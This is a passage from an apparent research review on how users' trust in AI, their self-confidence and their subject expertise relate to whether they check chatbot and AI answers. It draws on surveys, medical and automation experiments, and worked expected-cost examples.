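The closest thing to a replication is *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), a survey of 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye. Akgun and Toker used the same three confidence questions as Lee and colleagues but asked about students' general tendencies instead of particular tasks. Students who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others, so Akgun and Toker combined the answers into one score. That score barely correlated with whether students reported critical thinking (r = 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

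This is consistent with the earlier result. In Lee and colleagues' model, an extra point on all three scales changes the log-odds by −0.69 + 0.26 + 0.31, or −0.12. A combined score would hide most of the relationship, because the coefficient for confidence in the AI is negative and the other two are positive. The study suggests that researchers need to ask about specific tasks if they want people to distinguish confidence in the AI from confidence in themselves.

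Akgun and Toker also measured how credible students found generative AI, which is closer to general trust. The correlation between perceived credibility and critical thinking was 0.027. With 891 students, the margin of error is about 0.07, so a substantial negative relationship is unlikely. Lee and colleagues' explanation for their own null result can't apply here, because this simple correlation doesn't hold confidence in the AI constant. However, critical thinking was again a yes-or-no self-report that covered much more than checking.

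A much larger survey found that trust does predict less scrutiny. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) covers 47 countries, and the University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* gives the number of workers as 32,352. The relevant analysis includes only the workers, about three-quarters of the total, whose organizations use AI. They reported how often they did five things, including verifying the accuracy of AI output before using it, critically evaluating it, and thinking about the ethics of using it. The researchers combined the answers into a measure of critical engagement.

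Trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement, with a coefficient of −0.24. AI literacy predicted more (0.41), as did having seen performance benefits from AI at work (0.21). The employer's rules for responsible AI (0.11) and negative experiences with AI (0.06) were smaller predictors.

The survey measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on AI output in their work and to share information with AI tools. Being willing to rely on an answer is close to being willing to use it unchecked, so some of the −0.24 may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

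The coefficient also compares workers with the same AI literacy and the same experience of benefits. In practice these characteristics go together. Trust in AI at work had a correlation of 0.53 with positive effects of AI use, and correlations between 0.23 and 0.45 with AI knowledge, training and belief in one's own ability to use AI. We can use these figures to estimate the simple correlation between trust and critical engagement. If the coefficients are in standard deviations, and we take the highest figure for literacy and ignore the two smaller predictors, it is roughly

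−0.24 + 0.41 × 0.45 + 0.21 × 0.53 ≈ 0.06

With the lowest figure for literacy, the result is about −0.03. Among workers who are otherwise alike, those who trust AI more tend to engage less critically. But trusting workers also tend to know more about AI, which roughly offsets the effect of their trust, so the average trusting worker may engage about as critically as the average distrustful one.

### Users who trust chatbots and check them anyway

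In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 chatbot users, two-thirds of whom used one daily, to rate their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" and with a statement that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. The simple correlation between the two ratings was near zero (0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17).

Pyae argues that experienced users check output as a matter of routine and that trust has little to do with it. Some participants described themselves this way. One usually trusted the chatbot when it was given all the necessary data, but said they "always check the response". If checking is a routine, people who come to trust chatbots more would not necessarily check less.

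The null result is less secure than the paper suggests. Five participants gave the same answer to every rating question, which suggests that they weren't reading carefully. Their matching answers make any two questions look positively correlated. Without these participants, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae describes the null result as preserved, and the correlation is still not significant (p = 0.14). But removing five people moved the estimate noticeably, and a modest negative relationship is now quite plausible.

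Measuring each characteristic with a single question also adds random error, which pulls correlations toward zero. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflected real differences between people, a measured correlation of −0.12 would correspond to a true one of −0.12/0.6, or −0.20. Pyae acknowledges this problem and presents the result as evidence against a moderate or strong relationship, not as proof that there is none. The sample was also unusual, since 70% of participants were students and nearly half came from computing and IT.

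The participants seem to have opinions about what chatbots do badly that a general question about trust would miss. In 108 descriptions of when they trusted or doubted a chatbot, they mostly named particular weaknesses, such as mathematical errors and invented references. When asked what they always verified, 68% chose factual content and 37% chose creative ideas. Pyae did not ask how confident participants were in the AI on particular tasks, so the study can't test Lee and colleagues' main result.

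Trust correlated weakly and positively (0.19 to 0.23) with asking the chatbot to improve an answer, telling it that it was wrong, and wanting to approve its actions in advance. These correlations were not significant under a second method less sensitive to extreme answers, but they resemble Yazan and colleagues' finding that trusting participants wrote to the chatbot more.

The relationship may also be curved. Liang, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Understanding Nonlinear Relationship between User Verification Behavior and Perceived Credibility in ChatGPT*, surveyed 208 people and found that those who considered ChatGPT moderately credible verified its output more than those who considered it either more or less credible. This pattern appeared when social cues, which usually means features that make a system seem human, were lacking, and the relationship was weaker when they were abundant.

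There is a sensible reason for people with very low trust not to check, which is that they can throw the answer away. The expected-cost rule compared only checking with accepting. Take the earlier example, in which a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour. Suppose the user can also do the task without AI in 15 minutes, and has to do so whenever a check finds an error. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, the expected costs in minutes are:

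| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept without checking | 60p |
| Check | 2 + 0.2p × 60 + 0.8p × 15 = 2 + 24p |
| Discard and do the task by hand | 15 |

Checking is the best option when p is between about 6% and 54%. Below that range, it is better to accept the answer without checking, and above it, it is better not to use the AI.

A curve like this could produce a correlation near zero even if trust strongly affected checking, because the rise on one side would cancel the fall on the other. Pyae notes that the correlations can't rule out a curved relationship. But people who discard most AI answers are unlikely to become daily users, so most surveys of regular users should include few people on the left side of the curve. The result from Liang and colleagues also depends on a condition, and needs replication before it can explain other studies.

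### Does trust reduce checking, or does checking change trust?

If people who trust AI more check it less, the obvious explanation is that trust makes them stop checking. Kelley and colleagues asked an open question about whether, why and how people checked AI results, and received 890 usable answers. Some people said they checked because they didn't trust AI or had seen it make mistakes, and others said they didn't check because they trusted it. The question gave no examples of critical thinking that might have prompted these answers. Still, people can be wrong about their own motives, and trust is a more flattering reason for not checking than laziness, which one respondent gave as a reason.

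An experiment that logged behavior found the same negative relationship for individual answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Hovering over a citation displayed its web address, and the researchers counted this as a check. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, and tended to give lower trust ratings to the answers they checked.

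Ding and colleagues interpret this as skeptical people monitoring the chatbot, but participants gave their rating after they had the chance to check, so some may have become doubtful because they found an irrelevant web address. The regression also treats a person's ten answers as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the same study, which used random assignment, answers with citations received trust ratings about 0.4 points higher than answers without them, although most participants never looked at where the citations led. Being able to check an answer can therefore raise trust even when people don't check. Professional designers in *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) likewise said they trusted an AI tool more because it offered ways to check its output.

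The number of citations, by contrast, affected checking but not trust. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one citation. Average trust was almost identical, at 8.17 and 8.10. Some of this difference in checking may be accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over five links than one. But the result suggests that the way a page presents its sources can affect checking as much as the reader's opinion of the chatbot does.

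Checking can also affect trust, lowering it when it exposes errors but sometimes raising it. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues said they checked at first and became "more trusting" after a long period of use. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a company's AI tool for personnel questions, employees also built trust by checking and comparing answers.

If most checks confirm the AI's answers, people who check a lot will gradually come to trust it more. This would create a positive correlation between trust and checking, which could cancel a negative effect of trust on checking and leave surveys like Pyae's with a result near zero. The balance between the two effects would depend on how often the AI is wrong, so there could be a negative correlation with an unreliable chatbot and none with a better one.

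Ding and colleagues showed some participants random citations taken from other people's questions, expecting that those who checked one would trust later answers in the session less. They found no significant change in trust. However, they had few checks to analyze, and glancing at an irrelevant web address is a much weaker experience than discovering that an answer is false.

Finally, a third factor may drive both trust and checking, and in Lee and colleagues' result the most likely candidate is the task. An easy task gives people more confidence in the AI and less reason to think hard. When asked why they hadn't thought critically, 83 participants mentioned trust in or reliance on the AI, and 55 said the task was trivial. These reasons can be hard to separate. One participant, who wanted a passage to sound more professional, called it a simple task that ChatGPT could obviously do. The statistical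 model accounts for whether the task involved creation, information or advice, but not for how difficult or important it was, so some of the −0.69 may reflect easy tasks rather than an effect of confidence.

Users' experience and knowledge could also explain a link between trust and checking. Bouyzourn and Birch found that frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more, while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. Either could also affect checking directly. For example, students who understand the models may know which claims to look up.

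The workplace can influence both trust and checking. Employees in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* sometimes trusted answers without looking at the sources because the tool was an approved company platform. Of the 25 who answered a survey, 13 rarely or never clicked the sources, but some of them didn't need to verify an answer that was good enough for their purpose. Job rules can determine whether people check, regardless of trust. Company policy required one of Kelley and colleagues' respondents to check every response, while a marketing worker in Lee and colleagues' study left verification to another part of the team.

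## How does self-confidence weigh against confidence in the AI?

A translator who thinks a chatbot's French is good may still ignore its version of a sentence because she thinks her own French is better. What people do with an AI answer may therefore depend on how they rate the AI relative to themselves. Researchers studied this comparison decades before ChatGPT, in experiments on industrial automation.

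### The pasteurization plant

The best-known experiments are in John Lee's dissertation (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, supervised by Neville Moray. (This is a different Lee from the first author of the knowledge-worker survey.) Operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant that developed faults, and they could use automatic or manual control. As they worked, they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, used a later version of the plant with two pumps and a heater, in which operators tried to process as much orange juice as possible without burning it.

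Lee and Moray's model predicts the use of automation from the difference between the two ratings. In simplified form,

use of automation now = a × (trust − self-confidence) + b × previous use + operator's own bias + error

where a and b are weights estimated from the data. The model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers, and it also described operators' behavior in a further experiment with different faults. That is a very good fit, but some of it comes from previous use and personal bias. Someone who ran a pump automatically in one trial will probably do so in the next, so the percentages overstate what the difference between trust and self-confidence explains by itself. The biases matched operators' general attitudes toward automation, which suggests that a lasting trait mattered as well as the changing ratings.

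Gao and Lee added a threshold, so that operators switch only when the difference is large enough. In their model, the operator's preference for automation moves halfway toward the current difference in ability at each step (ignoring random noise and assuming the operator sees both abilities accurately). Suppose the preference starts at 0.30, and a fault then makes the automation 0.50 worse than manual control. The preference falls to −0.10 and then to −0.30, which is past the threshold of −0.27, so the operator takes over. If engineers then repair the automation so that it is 0.10 better than manual control, the preference rises toward 0.10 but never reaches the +0.27 needed to switch back, so the operator stays with manual control. A user who gave up on a chatbot after several mistakes might stay away from a better version for the same reason.

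Subtracting self-confidence from trust is also a sensible rule. Suppose a person and an AI choose different answers to a multiple-choice question, and there is no time to check. Let q be the person's chance of being right on such questions and a the AI's. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the odds that the AI is right and the person is wrong, as against the reverse, are

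[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, the log-odds for the AI minus the log-odds for the person. The person should follow the AI when the result is positive.

Patton (2023) found the same pattern in three later experiments, reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. Participants managed a warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could decide whether to use automation. In all three experiments, the difference between their trust in the automation and their self-confidence was related to how much they used the automation.

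### From choosing a controller to checking an answer

The plant operator chooses whether to do the task manually or leave it to the machine. People make a similar choice when they decide whether to ask a chatbot, so the model of the operator's choice should apply fairly well there. Once the chatbot has answered, however, they can accept the answer, check it, or discard it and do the work themselves. An operator who switches to manual control takes over the task but doesn't necessarily check the machine.

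In the plant, the closest thing to checking was monitoring, or watching what the automation was doing. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. In Patton's review of later research, trust had an average correlation of −0.31 with monitoring and only 0.13 with dependence on automation. Trust explains about 10% of the variation in monitoring and less than 2% of the variation in dependence. These figures don't measure self-confidence, and glancing at a gauge takes far less effort than tracing a claim to its source.

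It is also unclear how the gap between self-confidence and confidence in the AI relates to checking. People who think the AI is much better or much worse than they are can easily choose whose answer to use, and a check is unlikely to change that choice. A check is most useful to someone who thinks they and the AI are about equally good. If users reason this way, checking should peak when the gap is near zero, and a study that tests only for a straight-line relationship could miss this pattern.

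### Doing the task and judging the answer

Self-confidence in Lee and Moray's sense is confidence in doing the task, which gives people an alternative to the AI. Confidence in evaluating the AI's work makes checking it seem worth attempting. A tenant who could never write a legal letter demanding her deposit back can still see that the chatbot's letter names the wrong landlord, though she may not be able to tell whether the law it cites exists. Conversely, a programmer who could write a short script from scratch may struggle to find the bug in 300 lines of someone else's code.

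The expected-cost rule shows why self-confidence and confidence in the AI could affect checking differently. In the earlier example, a check took 2 minutes, an uncaught error wasted an hour, and a user who found an error had to do the task by hand. For three users, the table shows when checking takes less time on average than the other options.

| User | Time to do the task by hand | Share of errors the user expects a check to catch | Checking is cheapest when the chance of error is |
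|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 15 minutes | 80% | 6% to 54% |
| More confident in doing the task | 5 minutes | 80% | 5% to 19% |
| Less confident in evaluation | 15 minutes | 40% | 11% to 31% |

Greater confidence in doing the task mostly makes people discard doubtful answers sooner, because doing it themselves seems quick. Greater confidence in evaluating answers makes people check a wider range of them, including some they would otherwise have accepted or discarded unchecked. A study with only one general question about confidence could mix these effects. The knowledge-worker survey measured the two kinds of confidence separately, and both predicted somewhat more critical thinking, but its measure of critical thinking included more than checking.

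### Experiments that measured confidence in self and in the AI

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then request a plan the researchers had generated with GPT-4, and they did so for 81% of the events.

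Each additional standard deviation of confidence in the AI raised the log-odds of requesting its plan by 1.64, and each additional standard deviation of self-confidence lowered them by 1.68. The effects are almost equal and opposite, as Lee and Moray's subtraction would predict. (As with Yazan and colleagues' trust coefficient, the effect on the average rate of requests would be smaller.)

Confidence mattered much less after people had seen the AI's plan. Colombatto and colleagues measured how similar each participant's final plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. More than half of the plans written with the AI's help were over 80% similar to its text, so many people seem to have copied most of it however confident they were.

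The researchers had also removed an important step from each AI plan, and they call including it "response verification". Only 15% of plans written with the AI's help included the step, compared with 30% of the others. Neither kind of confidence predicted who included it, but with so few people doing so, a relationship would have been hard to detect.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed more steps and randomly assigned 300 people to receive either advice on two of the events or no advice. Self-confident participants included more of the missing steps (p = 0.002), but this relationship was not detectably different among people who received no advice and so had nothing to verify. The simpler explanation is that confident planners already knew more of the steps, rather than that they checked more.

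Colombatto and colleagues discuss an earlier chess experiment in which people's self-confidence influenced whether they accepted an AI's moves, while their confidence in the AI had little effect. They suggest that people have little basis for judging a program that proposes a move without giving its reasoning. A chatbot's long explanation gives people more to judge it by, though not necessarily anything reliable.

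Villavicencio and colleagues also collected both ratings in their study of medical questions and displays of the AI's uncertainty. After each question, participants rated their confidence in the AI's response and in their own final answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings from the main analysis, the gap between them, and the gap from an exploratory analysis.

| Display | Own answer | AI's response | Gap | Gap in exploratory analysis |
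|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 4.25 | 3.58 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| Uncertainty for each word | 4.16 | 3.62 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| One score for the whole answer | 4.09 | 3.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Score for each reasoning step | 3.96 | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

Participants in every group were more confident in themselves than in the AI. In both analyses, this gap was largest with plain answers and smallest with a score for each reasoning step. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores narrowed the gap by lowering self-confidence and raising confidence in the AI, but only the fall in self-confidence appears in both analyses. In the main analysis, confidence in the AI was slightly lower with step scores than with plain answers, and the differences between groups were not significant.

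The study describes the gap but does not test whether it predicts checking. The group with the smallest gap clicked fewer links and searched less than the group with plain answers, which could mean people check less when they feel less superior to the AI. But that group's step-by-step display also showed the AI's arguments for and against each answer, and some participants may have read those instead of clicking links or searching.

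The ratings of participants' own answers also probably do not measure self-confidence in Lee and Moray's sense. Participants gave them after reading the AI's response and having the chance to search the web, so a high rating could result from checking. They also agreed with the AI about two-thirds of the time, so both ratings often concerned the same conclusion. With plain answers, the gap between the two ratings was only 0.28 when the AI was right, but 1.28 when it was wrong and participants often chose the other option. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect doubts about particular answers rather than a general belief that they knew more medicine than the AI.

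Other experiments have recorded whether confident people override the AI. In a reasoning experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. If 50% would otherwise adopt it, one extra point would lower that to 37%. The analysis was a later addition to the main study, but it accounts for whether the person and the AI were right.

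*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a similar result for detecting lies. Among about 370 participants, those who thought they were better at it than the AI tended to give ratings further from the AI's (a correlation of 0.34). Both studies support the idea that people compare the AI with themselves, but neither shows whether confident people looked anything up before they disagreed.

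### People who overestimate their own skill

Self-confidence helps people decide when to follow an AI only if their self-confidence is roughly accurate. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 249 people and logic questions, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants chose one of four options, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on four questions out of every six. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right, and the researchers subtracted the true number from that estimate to measure overestimation.

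People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than people who judged their performance accurately. By the odds formula above, someone who gets half of such questions right should favor the AI's answer by two to one when the two disagree. If she believes she gets 80% right, she will favor her own answer by two to one and reject a lot of good advice.

This result may come partly from how He and colleagues measured overestimation, since participants estimated their score after seeing the advice. Two people might each get three questions right alone and expect to finish with four. One accepts a correct piece of advice, finishes with four, and counts as accurate, while the other rejects it, finishes with three, and counts as overestimating. Both had the same opinion of themselves, so the second person's overestimation results from ignoring the AI.

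Overconfidence can also make people accept wrong answers, if they overestimate their ability to judge. Someone who thinks that she would notice a mistake may treat reading the answer as a sufficient check. Suppose she starts with a 20% chance of error in mind and believes that she spots 90% of errors just by reading. If nothing looks wrong, she will put the remaining chance of error at

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2.4%

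This is below the 4.2% threshold for a two-minute check in the first example of the expected-cost rule, so she doesn't look it up. If she actually spots only 30% of errors, the remaining chance of an error is about 15%, and she should have checked.

People who are confident that they can evaluate an AI's answers could check outside sources more or less often as a result. They are more likely to open a source if they think they can understand it, but less likely if they think they can judge the answer just by reading it. Researchers would need to ask about these two abilities separately, and to record both when people override the AI's answer and when they visit a source.

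### Does changing people's self-confidence change what they do?

Most of these results are correlations, and self-confidence often goes with real ability. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to change self-confidence without changing skill. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that "self-confidence shaping" could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%, but that estimate does not come from such an experiment.

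Takayanagi and colleagues had 121 people read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Participants then saw an AI prediction and could revise their own. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its prediction 23% of the time if their self-confidence was above the median and 42% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimated what might happen if people who wrongly rejected the AI had behaved like the less confident group, and people who wrongly followed it like the more confident group. They did not test this by changing anyone's confidence.

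The comparison also has a problem because participants gave their prediction and their confidence on a single slider, from −100 (certain to fall) to 100 (certain to rise). If the AI predicts a fall, someone who starts at 10 and moves 20 points toward its prediction changes sides, while someone who starts at 90 and moves just as far does not. Confident participants could have given the AI as much weight as the others and still appeared to accept its advice less.

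A study by He and colleagues came closer to a test by randomly assigning some participants to a tutorial that showed them which questions they had got wrong and why. The tutorial made their estimates of their own performance more accurate. Participants who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves did worse, possibly because they came to think they were better than the AI. Across all participants, the improvement in appropriate reliance was not significant. This suggests that changing self-confidence can change reliance in both directions, though the tutorial also taught people about the questions and showed them that the AI made mistakes.

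*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a perspective paper on how AI affects people's judgments of their own ability, brings together two findings. He and colleagues found that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, and Ma and colleagues found that better calibrated self-confidence led to more rational reliance. Together, these findings suggest that designers should aim to make users' self-confidence accurate, not simply to raise or lower it.

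Patton describes conflicting results on whether practicing alone before using automation raises people's self-confidence. In one experiment, operators felt more self-confident if they had done the task manually first. In another, people who started with the automation had lower trust relative to their self-confidence.

None of these experiments recorded whether people consulted a source. Villavicencio and colleagues did, and two of their randomly assigned displays lowered participants' confidence in their own answers. Participants who saw a score for each reasoning step also clicked fewer links and searched less. Among those who saw one score for the whole answer, neither clicks nor searches changed significantly. Self-confidence fell less in that group (0.16 points, compared with 0.29), so the study could have missed a small effect on checking. But lower self-confidence was not consistently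 accompanied by less checking, and the step-by-step display may have reduced checking for another reason.

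## Do people who know the subject check more?

Self-confidence can be misplaced, so actual knowledge might better predict who checks well. But expertise in the subject could make people check more or less, because it affects several parts of the decision to check.

Suppose a pharmacist and her neighbor each ask a chatbot how much of a painkiller a child can safely take in a day. The pharmacist may see at once if the figure is too high. If she is unsure, she knows which reference work to use and can find the entry in seconds. She also has a strong reason to check, because she could lose her license over a wrong dose. But she may feel no need to check, or may check only the figures that seem odd to her.

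| What the expert does or faces | External checking | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes errors just by reading | Less | More |
| Knows where to look | More | More |
| Bears responsibility for mistakes | More | More, if the checks are good |
| Feels no need to look | Less | Fewer |
| Looks up only what seems odd | Less, but better aimed | More of the obvious errors, few of the plausible ones |

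The amount of external checking can therefore be a poor guide to how many errors an expert catches. Say the chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Twelve of the wrong answers and four of the right ones look odd to the pharmacist. She looks up those 16 and catches 90% of the errors among them, or about 11. Nothing looks odd to her neighbor, who looks up 50 answers at random. Ten of them are wrong, and he catches 60% of those, or six. The pharmacist looks up about a third as many answers as her neighbor but catches nearly twice as many errors.

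Now suppose the chatbot's mistakes become more plausible, and only five of the 20 look odd to the expert. She catches four or five, while her neighbor still catches six. An expert who relies on noticing what looks wrong does worse as errors become more plausible.

### What users say about their own knowledge

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, published in December 2025, concludes that most failures to verify what a model said appeared to stem from a lack of expertise and domain knowledge. Its researchers surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email. Five had never used a language model. The other 187 received four multiple-choice and 11 open questions about their experiences, all optional. One researcher sorted the open answers into categories and another double-checked the result.

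About 11% of the users said they did not verify at all, but only 3% of participants, or five or six people, explained why. The paper quotes two of them. One thought ChatGPT was "reputable", and the other trusted that its information came from valid Google sources. Both comments are about trust in ChatGPT and don't show how well the person knew the subject. The second may also reflect a misunderstanding of how ChatGPT works, which is a gap in AI literacy. The survey didn't test anyone's knowledge or compare people who knew more with people who knew less.

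Another participant described the opposite pattern, and was more likely to verify an answer when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge. By contrast, some of the knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues said they lacked the knowledge to inspect AI answers. Both accounts are plausible, since people who don't know a subject have more reason to check and more difficulty doing so. Self-reports may not settle which effect is larger, because some participants in the German-language survey said they always verified and then described relying uncritically on the model's summaries.

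### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The clearest comparison by experience comes from radiology and doesn't involve a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms and were shown suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

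| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, but still incorrectly rated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Moderate experience seems to have helped very little, although the estimates are rough because there were 27 people in three groups. A radiologist judges a mammogram by looking at it and can't find the answer in a reference book, so the result concerns recognizing errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI output. It adds that people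 defer to the AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested 28 physicians from one Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels, from doctors who had just finished residency to consultant hematologists (specialists in blood diseases). Each physician diagnosed five real cases of rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten candidate diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. Only the two groups without specialist experience improved significantly. Once everyone had seen the model's list, the differences between levels were no longer significant.

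Yu and colleagues planted no errors, but the model's list sometimes left out the correct diagnosis. When it did, the odds that a physician's answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times as high (95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868). The researchers interpret this as a sign that faulty output misleads doctors. But the outcome includes answers that didn't change, and a list without the correct diagnosis could hardly lead anyone to it. The odds ratio would therefore be large even if no one had been misled. Physicians also rated these lists as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The study shows that less experienced doctors had more to gain from the model, but not whether specialists are better at rejecting its mistakes.

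*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 registered physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

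Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored an average of 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably closer to 28 points, assuming that scores on the other three did not change. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger still.

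These physicians had medical degrees, training in evaluating AI output, and access to other resources, but the errors still misled many of them. The trial had no novice group, so it can't show whether medical knowledge partly protected the physicians. Its main outcomes also measured the diagnoses, not how often physicians opened another source before accepting one.

### When experts read the sources

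Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked more closely at how experts judge evidence, studying 46 physicians who worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each physician was given 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

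Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with gains at every level of experience. But in 48 decisions, CORA was wrong when the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where no passage seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

All of these physicians checked, because the procedure required it. Checking was difficult because a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer that it doesn't establish. The physicians were also checking the AI only against sources it had selected, because Chanda and colleagues had asked them not to consult others. This took away one of an expert's main advantages, knowing where else to look.

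The contrast between 92% and 34.8% is based on very few decisions, and the confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive passages at random. A physician who was unsure of her first answer may have been quicker to see support for CORA's answer, so the passages may not have caused all of the switching. Chanda and colleagues do not report whether more experienced physicians resisted wrong answers better.

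Medical training might give doctors the habit of testing claims against evidence, as well as knowledge of the subject. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) examined this with an invented disease, so that nobody could have prior knowledge of it. In the first experiment, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years of experience decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI, which was not a language model, had labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as much less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

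After each decision the physicians saw whether the patient recovered, so they could have discovered that the labels were wrong. But they treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. When they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

The physicians' choices probably made the error hard to see. Treating 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to learn how often such patients recover without the drug. The rating of 69.5 is almost exactly the recovery rate with the drug, which is the rating someone would give if they ignored the untreated patients. An earlier experiment by the same team had found this pattern among anonymous internet users. We can't say whether the physicians did any better, since the two groups took part in different studies.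 But their training did not lead most of them to test the labels properly.

### Experts who knew no more than novices

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people from an online research platform. Participants read short messages in which a tutor praises a student, and judged whether the praise was effective. According to the guidelines they received, effective praise credits the student's effort instead of their ability. In most conditions they also saw GPT-4's judgment. The researchers chose the messages so that GPT-4 was wrong on four of every 20.

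The table shows how often each group gave a wrong answer when they saw no AI judgment and when they saw one without an explanation.

| Items | AI judgment | Tutors wrong | Non-tutors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the AI got wrong | Hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Those the AI got wrong | Shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Those the AI got right | Hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Those the AI got right | Shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |

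The tutors gave less weight to the AI's judgments than the non-tutors did, whether those judgments were right or wrong. Seeing a wrong judgment raised the error rate by about 14 points for tutors and 22 for non-tutors, while seeing a correct one lowered it by about 5 points for tutors and 9 for non-tutors. The results for wrong judgments alone therefore don't show that tutors were better at catching the AI's mistakes.

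Without AI, tutors were right 69.6% of the time and non-tutors 71.4%, which is not a significant difference, so the tutors had no obvious reason to follow the AI less. Chen and colleagues suggest that they may have been skeptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise. Because the AI was right on 80% of the items, following it tended to raise scores, and non-tutors scored slightly higher with its help than tutors did (74.2% compared with 70.3%). If the error rates in the table stayed the same, tutors would score higher than non-tutors only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time.

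The comparison has other weaknesses. Every participant first completed a short training module on praise, which may have taught the non-tutors most of what the tutors knew. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39, so age may have contributed to the difference. And participants spent an average of six or seven seconds on each item when they saw the AI's judgment alone, and 10 to 13 seconds when it came with an explanation, which leaves little time to look anything up. The study measures how willing people were to override the AI, and knowing more did not make them more willing.

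### Programmers and scientists

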